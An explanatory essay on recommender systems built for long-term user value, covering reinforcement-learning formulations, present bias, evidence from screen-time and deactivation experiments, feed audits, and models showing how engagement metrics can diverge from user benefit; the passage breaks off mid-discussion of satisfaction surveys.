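# Designing recommender systems for long-term value when users differ in how they respond to immediate rewards

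## Recommendation as a sequence of decisions, and users who reverse their own plans

A recommender system is software that picks items for a particular person from a collection too large to browse, such as posts, videos, films or products. On the large social platforms it orders the feed, and so determines most of what a user sees there. Engineers mostly train these systems on engagement, meaning observable use such as clicks, likes, watch time and session length. Engagement is plentiful and easy to record, but it is an imperfect guide to lasting value, meaning what a user gains from an item in their own considered judgement, because people sometimes watch things they would rather have skipped. People also differ in how strongly an immediate reward pulls them.

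Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, from the rewards that follow its choices, how to make a series of choices that increases total reward over time. Designers can use it to optimize recommendations for more than the next click. Economists and psychologists have theories of how people weigh rewards over time and learn from them. A recommender built for long-term value needs reinforcement learning to choose what to recommend and these theories to model how the user will respond.

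### How a feed scores and ranks

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, describes a three-stage pipeline that the major social feeds share. The system selects candidate items, ranks them by a score, and then assembles the feed, spacing out repeated authors and inserting adverts. Most of the debate about recommenders concerns the ranking score.

X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026). The documentation that X (2026) published with an update in May gives the scoring rule. A neural network reads the user's history of engagement and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, lingering on the post, muting the author and reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

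score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. If, for illustration, the weights were 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block, a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block would score 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15.

Instagram's feed works in much the same way. In *Baseline and Incremental*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a weighted sum of engagement predictions, whose weights Meta tunes through live experiments against a few main measures of the product's success. They found that the predicted chance of a like had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habit and would be the same for almost any post. They keep the raw prediction and add a second term,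 with its own weight, for how far the prediction for a post exceeds a baseline such as the viewer's usual rate. In live tests that switched the two terms on and off separately, 17 of 26 comparisons significantly favoured having both, and one favoured having only one.

Scores of this kind are short-sighted because they add up what the viewer will probably do with this post and leave out how the post alters the next visit. Meta can partly make up for this by raising the weight of any signal that tends to go with more frequent visits. But each weight applies to a kind of action, so it cannot account for how a plain introductory video today would make a better one worth watching tomorrow.

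Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, attribute the short-sightedness of the usual methods to the assumption that every visit comes from a new user drawn at random from the population. Under that assumption, nothing the system does on one visit can affect another. Their example is a car maker's website. One strategy shows a discount at once, and visitors either take it or leave for good. The other first shows a finance offer and a service deal, then the discount. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the first strategy gets 20 clicks from 100 visitors who come once each, while the second gets 40 clicks from 100 visitors who come four times each. The first strategy has more clicks per visit (20% against 10%), but the second has twice as many clicks per visitor. Clicks per visit hides the effect of the strategy on how often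 people return. Both measures count only clicks, so even clicks per visitor measures engagement, just over a longer period.

### One feed as a Markov decision process

The standard way to take the longer view is to write the feed as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of repeated choice in which the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and the action taken. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, did so for the product feed of the Chinese retailer JD.com, in one of the earlier systems of this type. Their version has these parts:

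- **State:** the user's identity and the browsing so far, with each item shown, the user's response and the time spent on it.
- **Action:** the next item to show, out of those the user has not yet seen.
- **Transition:** the probability of each possible next state. The uncertainty comes from the user, who may click, skip, buy or leave.
- **Reward:** a weighted sum of clicks, scrolling depth and a return-time term, which is a constant divided by the time between two visits. A user who comes back after one day thus earns the system four times as much on that term as one who comes back after four.
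- **Discount factor:** a number γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now.

A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The value of showing an item and then following the policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

value = expected (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ for the next, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. With γ at 0 the later terms vanish, and if the reward is a click the best policy is simply the one that predicts the next click.

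The discount factor γ, which the engineers choose, can reverse the ranking of two items even when the predictions about the user stay the same. For example, one item has a sensational headline that is sure to get a click, worth 1, but the user then leaves in annoyance. A second item brings 0.6 now and leaves the user willing to continue, which brings another 0.6 on each of the next two steps. At γ = 0 the first item wins, 1 to 0.6. At γ = 0.9 the second is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486, or about 1.63, and it wins at any γ above roughly 0.46. The formulation is still in use, and *RecoMind* (2025) applies it to raise engagement over a whole session, learning from a simulator of user feedback.

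### Present bias

People discount later rewards too. In the textbook account they do so exponentially, which means that each further period of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor δ. Such a person may be very impatient but never changes a plan merely because its date has come closer, since they compare a reward on Tuesday with one on Wednesday the same way on Monday as they do on Tuesday.

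Experiments on animals and humans pointed to something else, a steep discount over short delays and a shallow one over long delays. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), captured the pattern with a formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised in 1968 for altruism between generations. It applies one extra factor, β, to everything that is not immediate. The weights on rewards now, one period later, two periods later and so on are

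1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting. When β is below 1, the person has present bias, which means they give extra weight to immediate rewards. This makes people reverse their own earlier plans. Today, a reward two periods away counts δ times as much as a reward one period away. Tomorrow, the nearer reward is immediate, and the later one counts only βδ times as much.

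Suppose a recommended video clip is worth 6 to a user tonight. The outside option, what the user would do instead of watching, is to go to sleep, which is worth 10 tomorrow. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so that the user halves every future reward, however far away it is. At night, the user values the clip at 6 and sleep at 5, and watches the clip. If the user had decided a day earlier, both rewards would have been in the future. The user would have valued the clip at 3 and sleep at 5, and planned to sleep.

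Ordinary impatience does not produce this reversal. An exponential discounter who halves rewards for every day of delay also watches at night, when the clip is worth 6 and the sleep 5. But this person also plans to watch a day ahead, when the clip is worth 3 and the sleep, two days off, is worth 2.5. The two users' viewing logs for the evening are identical, but only the first user has acted against a plan. The first user's choice is short-term reward seeking in the strict sense, which means choosing an immediate reward over a larger later benefit that the user would prefer on reflection.

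Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled 86 studies of present bias in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. The average β was 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). The β of 0.5 in the worked case is well below both averages. At 0.75, the user would value the sleep at 7.5 even at night, more than the clip's 6. With δ at 1, the user reverses the plan only when β is less than the clip's value divided by the sleep's, which is 0.6 here.

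Users above and below the 0.6 threshold behave differently when offered the same clip. An average of 0.75 does not show how many people fall below 0.6, and neither does its confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the mean rather than the spread between people. The threshold also depends on the clip. If the system finds one worth 8 tonight, the threshold rises to 0.8 and the average user now watches too, despite having planned to sleep when, viewed in advance, sleep was worth 7.5 and the clip 6. A system that gets better at finding immediately appealing items can therefore draw in users with ordinary present bias.

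Media choices show such reversals. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, followed customers of an online DVD rental service for four months. The same customer kept films that people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, significantly longer than films such as action movies. Customers choose a rental days before they watch it, so their orders are closer to their plans, while their return dates are closer to their impulses. A feed that plays the next item immediately has no record of what users would have chosen in advance.

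People also differ in whether they foresee their reversals. Laibson assumed that they do and therefore look for commitments, such as savings they cannot quickly spend. The economist George Akerlof had analysed people who do not foresee them. This matters for design because a user who foresees the late night may welcome a way to restrict their later choices, while a user who does not will see no use for one. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform that learns only from behaviour to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because the guest keeps emptying it.

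### How people and software learn from rewards

The worked case took the worth of the clip as known. In life a person has to learn it, and the simplest model of how runs on prediction error, the gap between the reward that came and the reward the person expected:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − old estimate)

The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1. Someone who expects 2 from opening an app and gets 6 has an error of 4. With a learning rate of 0.1 the new estimate is 2.4, and with a rate of 0.5 it is 4. If the app keeps delivering 6, the slow learner closes about two thirds of the gap after ten visits, while the fast learner closes nearly all of it after five. The fast learner gives up sooner when the feed turns dull, and overreacts more to a single lucky or unlucky visit.

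Zou and colleagues' recommender learns by a rule of the same form. Its error is the reward just received, plus γ times the estimated value of the best next item, minus the old estimate for the item it showed. The middle term lets later rewards affect the estimated values of the recommendations that led to them.

Psychologists distinguish two ways people use experience to decide what to do. In model-free control, a person acts on values learned from past rewards, for example by opening an app because it was rewarding before. This takes little effort, but the learned values are slow to change when circumstances do. In model-based control, a person plans by predicting consequences, for example that one clip will lead to several more when they have a meeting at eight. If the meeting is moved, they can change the plan immediately.

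Present bias is separate from whether a person plans or acts on stored values. A planner with β at 0.5 can foresee the tired morning and still watch the clip. How a user decides matters to a designer because a planner can take a warning about tomorrow into account, while the same warning may do little for someone acting on stored values.

### User reward and system reward

Researchers apply the terms of reinforcement learning to both the recommender and the user. Zou and colleagues treat the recommender as the learner and the user as part of its environment. *MTRec* (2025), a method tested on a short-video platform, instead models the user as the one who acts and collects rewards.

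| | Recommender as learner | User as learner |
|---|---|---|
| State | The user's history | The user's history and the item on screen |
| Action | Which item to show | How to respond to it |
| Reward | System reward: the number the recommender is trained to maximise | User reward: what the person experiences or learns from |
| Weight on later rewards | γ, which engineers set | β and δ, which belong to the person |

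User reward and system reward are easy to confuse because a like can count as both. The likes on a photograph reward the person who posted it, who may learn to post more, and each like is also one term in the ranking system's reward. Neither reward is the same as lasting value. In the worked case, the clip might give the system 1 for a completed view and the user 6 in amusement, while the user loses a night's sleep that they value, on reflection, at 10.

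*MTRec* models the two rewards separately. It infers the user's private satisfaction, which it calls mental reward, by inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would make the behaviour sensible. It then adds the inferred reward, scaled by a constant, to the training signal. Its weakness is the assumption that users always maximise their accumulated mental reward, which present-biased users do not do. If someone plans at noon not to watch and then watches at midnight, the method treats watching as the better choice for them, so the inferred reward leaves out their regret.

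The evaluation then fails to keep engagement and satisfaction separate. In a seven-day live test, average viewing time was about 7% higher than with a system trained on clicks, and *MTRec* takes this as a sign of better recommendations. But viewing time measures engagement, which would rise if people found the videos more satisfying or if they stayed up later watching them.

A longer horizon does not remove the difficulty either. The return-time term at JD.com assumes that satisfied users come back sooner, but a user who opens the app every night despite resolving not to earns the system the same reward as a satisfied user who does the same. Raising γ gives more weight to future system reward but does not change the user's β.

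The design task is to find a policy that raises lasting value for users who differ in present bias, learning rates and outside options, using logs that record little besides engagement. The difficulty depends first on how much use goes against what people want. If very little does, engagement is an adequate objective. Otherwise the designer has to decide what the system should maximise, measure how individual users respond to rewards, and separate an item's temptation (its immediate pull) from its lasting value in data that mix the two. Those answers inform the choice of state, reward and horizon, and the methods for learning from outcomes that arrive days or weeks after the recommendation. A capable learning algorithm will also need constraints, particularly against preference shift, in which the system raises its reward by changing what users want. Someone then has to test whether users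 are better off, and decide how much control they get and how much the system may infer about them.

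## How much use goes against what users want: the evidence

Researchers cannot tell from viewing logs whether a user has broken a plan, so they need a record of what people would choose in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) obtained one in *Digital Addiction* by letting people restrict their phone use a day ahead.

Their experiment ran from March to July 2020. They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram adverts that gave no hint of the study's subject. The final sample was 1,933 people. An app called Phone Dashboard recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, this totalled 153 minutes a day on average. About 42% of participants thought they used their phones the right amount, and nearly all the others thought they used them too much.

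### A bonus to measure habit, a limit to measure self-control

Economists divide addiction into habit formation, in which use today raises demand for use tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use more than they would have chosen for themselves beforehand, as the present-biased viewer does at bedtime. Allcott and colleagues designed a treatment for each part and randomized the two treatments independently.

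To measure habit, the researchers offered a quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, which shows only that people respond to money. The evidence of habit is that after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

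To measure self-control, the researchers let 60% of the participants set a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Once an app reached its limit, most users either had to wait some minutes before they could extend it or could not extend it at all. Nobody earned anything by setting a limit, and a person who always keeps to their plans has no use for one. Yet 89% of the group at some point set limits low enough to restrict their use, and 78% still had such limits in the final three weeks. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the function for three weeks.

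The control group's predictions suggest that people foresee most of their lapses. After a reminder of their recent use, participants in the group still underestimated their use over the next three weeks, but only by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%.

### From 16% to 31%

The study's best-known result, which comes from a model fitted to the experiment, is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In the model, temptation is an extra value per hour that users act on in the moment but would not count in advance.

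The researchers estimated temptation in dollars by comparing the two treatments. A bonus of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar of the hourly rate if the response is proportional. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, the same reduction that a charge of about $1.09 an hour would produce.

Habit then multiplies the effect. Judging by how the effect of the bonus faded, an extra minute of daily use, kept up indefinitely, eventually adds about 0.49 of a minute through habit. The added use strengthens the habit in its turn, so the long-run effect of temptation is

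24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

or 31% of 153 minutes.

The 16% therefore has direct experimental support, while the 31% also depends on the model of habit. The limits' effect on use shrank slightly over the weeks, whereas it should have grown if habits fade as the model assumes. Allcott and colleagues suggest that motivation may have waned, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. Other assumptions, if anything, make the estimate too low. The main calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, although many people could extend theirs. Most of the alternative calculations gave larger effects, as did reweighting the sample to resemble the American population.

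People also spent about 12 of the 22 minutes freed by the limits on other phone apps, for which they had been less likely to set limits. The bonus produced no detectable shift to other apps, and the researchers do not know why the two treatments differed.

### Many minutes, a small loss per person

People differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song), a policy paper from June 2026, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The paper infers this spread from how tightly people set their limits. A user who is unaware of a self-control problem would set no limit and so appear to have no problem, so the low end may include some of the people who are worst at judging their own self-control.

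The policy paper also estimates the cost of the excess use at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across American users. The per-person figure is close to the $4.20 people would give up for the limits. Estimates of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for a single platform. The loss is small relative to the time spent because the excess minutes are worth only slightly less to the user than whatever would replace them. The calculation leaves out any harm or benefit that builds up over years.

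The bonus slightly raised an index of subjective well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation, or SD, measures the typical spread of scores between people). The gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. The limits raised the index by 0.04 SD, which was not statistically significant. Both treatments brought people's screen time closer to what they called ideal.

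Allcott and colleagues warn that the participants were adult volunteers, studied in the first months of a pandemic and before short video had spread across the platforms. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and an unexplained setting in a menu would probably have had less effect. The 31% is also hard to apply to recommenders because the limits closed whole apps, including the web browser, so the figure covers messages from friends and ordinary web searches as well as anything a ranking algorithm chose.

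### The dispute over the word addiction

Social media addiction does not appear in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, and some critics think the term does damage. Mike Masnick argues this in Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026), drawing on two studies in the journal *Scientific Reports*. The first, a nationally representative survey of adult Instagram users, found that about 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction on a clinical scale, while 18% agreed at least somewhat that they felt addicted. In the second, some participants read a warning from the US Surgeon General that heavy use is addictive and then reflected on their own use. They reported less control over their use than a comparison group, blamed both themselves and the app more, and recalled more failed attempts to cut back.

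The 2% and the 31% are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of minutes. Someone who scrolls for 20 minutes longer than planned each night adds to the 31% but is far from a clinical threshold. The 2% also depends on where researchers set that threshold. Allcott and colleagues adapted some of their questions from a related scale, and 41% of their participants often or always had at least one sign of more severe addiction.

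The critics also argue that most heavy use is habit in the psychologist's sense, an automatic response to a familiar situation. Someone picks up the phone at the bus stop because they always do, without any craving. This point is harder to answer because the bonus experiment cannot rule it out. Allcott and colleagues measured only that lower use persisted, and they say that learning, changes in people's networks of friends, or automatic responses to cues could each explain it. If temptation drives the excess use, recommending less tempting items should reduce it, but someone who opens the app automatically will probably keep opening it whatever the feed contains.

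The evidence that the label itself does harm is weaker. Two minutes of reading changed how people described their control over their Instagram use, but the evidence doesn't show whether they then used it differently. The finding does raise a doubt about surveys that ask about addiction, since the *Scientific Reports* researchers cite earlier work in which just seeing an addiction scale lowered people's sense of well-being. Allcott and colleagues asked all participants 16 such questions before offering anyone a limit. The comparison between groups is still fair because everyone answered them, but the questions may have made the limits more attractive.

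### Using a platform one would rather see abolished

People can also use a platform against their wishes without any failure of self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The students first priced leaving by themselves, then leaving while the researchers asked the other participating students at their university to leave too. Finally, they priced a shutdown for all the participating students, including themselves. They knew their answers could determine real payments and deactivations.

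| Average valuation by users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they require to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they require when others get the same request | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The sign changes because the last question changes the outside option. A student who leaves alone misses what everyone else is doing, but would miss much less if the whole campus left too. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to a student with average valuations. Being the only one without it is worth −$79, because the student would need to be paid $55 to quit alone. The student is therefore better off staying, but would prefer that nobody on campus had TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

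The bedtime viewer abandons an earlier plan when the time comes, and a time limit set in the afternoon solves the problem whatever other people do. The trapped student would make the same choice a week ahead as in the moment, so has no reason to set a limit. An agreement among many students to leave together would help. The same person can have both problems, and each may make the other worse. Allcott and colleagues point out that one user's excessive use makes the platform more attractive to others and staying away less attractive, a feedback loop that their model omits.

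*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished did not exist. Some also mentioned entertainment, information and addiction. The researchers put the same questions to users of map apps to check whether students simply dislike digital products, large technology companies or the time other people spend on their phones. Map users wanted less money to accept a shutdown than to stop using the app on their own, but they still wanted to be paid.

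*How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026), from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), cites a survey of university students with similar figures for TikTok, $59 and $28. The university's own research is a theoretical model by Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton, in which a few people join early for the status and others follow because staying away starts to put them at a disadvantage. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* adds that a platform can grow by making users care more about how they compare with others, for instance by displaying likes and follower counts, even though this leaves them worse off. If so, growth in users is weak evidence that a product benefits them.

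The size of the trap is uncertain. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The students also put the chance of the large Instagram shutdown at only about 45%, although those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. The study also concerns whole platforms, and students might be just as trapped on a TikTok with a purely chronological feed if their friends used it.

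### What the ranking contributes

Studying the ranking algorithm requires comparing different feeds on the same app. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this for Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like these when they used Twitter.

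| Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

The algorithm's selection was also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 SD, and left readers feeling worse about the other side by 0.17 SD. Readers felt more sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

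Across all tweets, the engagement-based feed matched people's stated preferences slightly better than the chronological one, and it did worse only on politics. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, and the audit suggests that little of this extra time went to tweets they valued more. But the audit did not measure time, so it cannot show how much of the extra time was unwanted.

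Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted among the roughly twenty they had rated. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Because the pool was so small, and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of it, the exercise is weak evidence of what a platform could do with millions of posts.

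In a later audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values the algorithm promoted with what users said they valued in life. They collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as caring, tradition or security. To separate the effect of the ranking from users' choice of accounts, they looked only at posts from accounts each user followed. The values in the posts available from those accounts correlated moderately with users' own (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

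Epstein and colleagues think replies may be the cause. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to things they object to, and the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They have not yet tested this explanation causally. A mismatch of values also doesn't prove regret, since someone who puts caring first may still be glad to have read a post about border security.

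Both audits isolate what the ranking selects at one moment, while field experiments can isolate its effects on people over weeks. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. The reverse switch had no comparable effect, partly because users kept following the activist accounts they had found through the algorithm. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with 9,386 users, which compared the platforms' default ranking with five alternatives and found significant effects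 on polarisation, positive experiences and time spent. The ranking therefore has effects separate from those of the app, though a rise in engagement does not show that users were better off.

There is also good reason to think personalised ranking helps people. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues that compared personalised rankings with a single bestseller order for everyone. Personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, though some consumers gained more than others. This is the most direct evidence here that a ranking can leave users better off, and a designer who abandoned personalisation to avoid temptation would lose those gains. However, economists usually infer consumer surplus from people's choices, which counts a choice as a benefit even if the person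 regrets it. That assumption is safer for a considered purchase than for the next video in an autoplaying feed.

None of these experiments measures how much unwanted use the ranking causes. The 2026 policy paper by Allcott and colleagues suggests how one might. They call a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time in future. Both kinds increase use, so researchers cannot tell them apart by time spent, but could use the limits people set for themselves instead. A researcher could randomly assign users to two rankings, offer everyone the same limit function, and compare the limits each group sets. If the ranking that increases use also leads people to set tighter limits, at least some of the extra time is unwanted.

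## Choosing what the system should maximise

When people spend longer on an app, they may be enjoying it more or finding it harder to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a platform can confuse the two. They assume the platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users' behaviour rather than from pursuing profit.

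### The deliberate self and the impulsive self

The model represents the user as two decision-makers. A deliberate self decides whether to open the app, taking into account how the whole visit is likely to go. During the visit, an impulsive self reacts to each item first. If the item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight to the next one without considering whether to leave. The deliberate self can end the visit only after an item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

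Each item has an average value to the deliberate self until that self loses interest, after which further items are worth nothing to it. The user also gives up the outside option, such as a few minutes of sleep, for every item consumed. Kleinberg and colleagues model temptation as an item's "moreishness", the chance that it leads the user to continue on impulse.

Take first a feed with no moreishness, where the user leaves as soon as interest runs out. Let s be the chance of that happening after any given item, and L the expected number of items in a visit. The user always sees one item and then, with probability 1 − s, is back in the same position as at the start. So

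L = 1 + (1 − s) × L, which gives L = 1 ÷ s.

A user with a 0.5 chance of stopping after each item sees 2 items on average, and a user with a 0.05 chance sees 20. A longer session is a good sign on this feed because people stay only while they want to.

Moreishness adds a second stretch to the visit, after the deliberate self has had enough. If each item carries the user on with probability p, the expected number of unwanted items is p ÷ (1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5, 3 when it is 0.75 and 19 when it is 0.95. The net benefit of the visit is

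wanted items × (value − outside option) − unwanted items × outside option.

The table uses invented figures, with a value of 3 per item and an outside option of 1.

| Feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping 0.5, no moreishness | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of stopping 0.2, no moreishness | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of stopping 0.5, moreishness 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
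| Chance of stopping 0.5, moreishness 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of stopping 0.5, moreishness 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 11 if opened | −5 if opened |

Suppose a platform starts with the feed in the first row and tries two changes. One holds people's interest longer, and the other makes the items harder to leave. Both raise the average session from 2 items to 5, so they would look equally good in an experiment that measures session length. But the first change raises the user's benefit from 4 to 10, while the second cuts it to 1.

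In the last row, the deliberate self foresees that a visit would leave the user worse off, so it does not open the app. If a platform kept raising moreishness, sessions would grow steadily to 6 items and then fall to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. They also prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit.

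A somewhat moreish feed can still be better for the user, because gripping items are often good ones. Suppose an item's value is 3 + 2p, where p is its moreishness, instead of a constant 3. At a moreishness of 0.5, the user sees 3 items and gains 5, compared with 4 from a feed with no moreishness. But sessions keep getting longer well past the point where the benefit peaks. They are longest at a moreishness of about 0.88, when the user sees between 9 and 10 items and gains nothing.

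Engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit even when users aren't acting on impulse. A single repair video worth 5 gives a net benefit of 4, while three rambling ones worth 2 each together give a net benefit of 3 and triple the session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed in their model is worse for the user than another available feed, it is either more moreish or holds interest for longer with items of lower value, as the rambling videos do. If no item is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

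The model leaves out habit and assumes that users can predict how a visit will go. Its parameters depend on the person as well as the feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) includes this model as a special case and lets the length of a visit depend on what the user came for.

### Watch time and retention

Watch time captures attention, and it was a better target than clicks. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time, which reduced clicks at first but increased retention in the long run. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives this example in reporting on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It concludes that ranking by predicted engagement retains users better than a chronological feed does. But many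 participants had found that engaging items tended to be of lower quality, especially in politics and health.

Maximising watch time serves users with the strongest impulses poorly, because items they watched but did not want count as successes. It also serves light users poorly, because a small share of people produce most of the engagement the system learns from.

Retention, meaning whether or how soon a user comes back, is better evidence of benefit than visit length, because in the model the deliberate self decides whether to visit, while the impulsive self controls how long the visit lasts. The feed in the table might have two users, one with an outside option of 1 and the other, who has more to do, with 1.5. When moreishness rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the first user's benefit falls from 3 to 1, which is still enough to keep them coming. The second user's benefit falls from 1.5 to −1.5,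 so they leave. The average visit grows from 3 items to 5, but the number of active users halves, and total viewing drops from 6 items to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching for this combination of longer visits and fewer visitors.

Two older experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite show a similar reversal, in which results from the first few weeks were misleading. Facebook removed some of the quality terms, such as the one for clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen within three months.

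Retention is only a partial measure of welfare in the model, although *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, remarks in passing that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. A return visit shows that the user expects some net benefit, but not how much. The first user, for example, comes back whether the benefit is 3 or 1.

Outside the model, a return may not show even that much. People open apps without deliberating, out of habit or because a friend sent a link. Like JD.com's return-time term, retention counts a compulsive return the same as a satisfied one, so a system trained on it will favour whatever sustains the compulsion. Others return deliberately because being the only one to stay away would be worse, as in the product market traps that Bursztyn and colleagues describe. Retention is therefore a bad measure of value for compulsive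 users and people whose alternatives are poor.

Researchers at Meta have shown that whether users return can have little to do with what they value on reflection. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of a video feed in 18 countries. It asked one group how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one just shown, a second group whether the video had been worth their time, and a third how well it matched their interests. The researchers then used past behaviour and other background data to predict who would return the next day, with an accuracy of 78%. Adding the answer about coming back raised this to 83%, while neither of the other answers made a significant difference.

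Asking people whether a video was worth their time added almost nothing to a forecast of whether they would return. Asking how likely they were to come back may have improved the forecast partly because people know their own habits. A compulsive user can truthfully answer "very likely" after a video they wish they had skipped. Bakhshi and colleagues added predictions of users' answers about coming back to the live ranking for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, but "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.4%. They acknowledge that these results do not establish longer-run value to users.

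### Asking people what they think

Surveys can capture judgements that behaviour does not reveal, but few people answer them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. It shows a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the questions get a tap, which gives less than one answer for every 10,000 views. A model has to predict how everyone else would have answered, and at one platform in the 2024 workshop such predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers.

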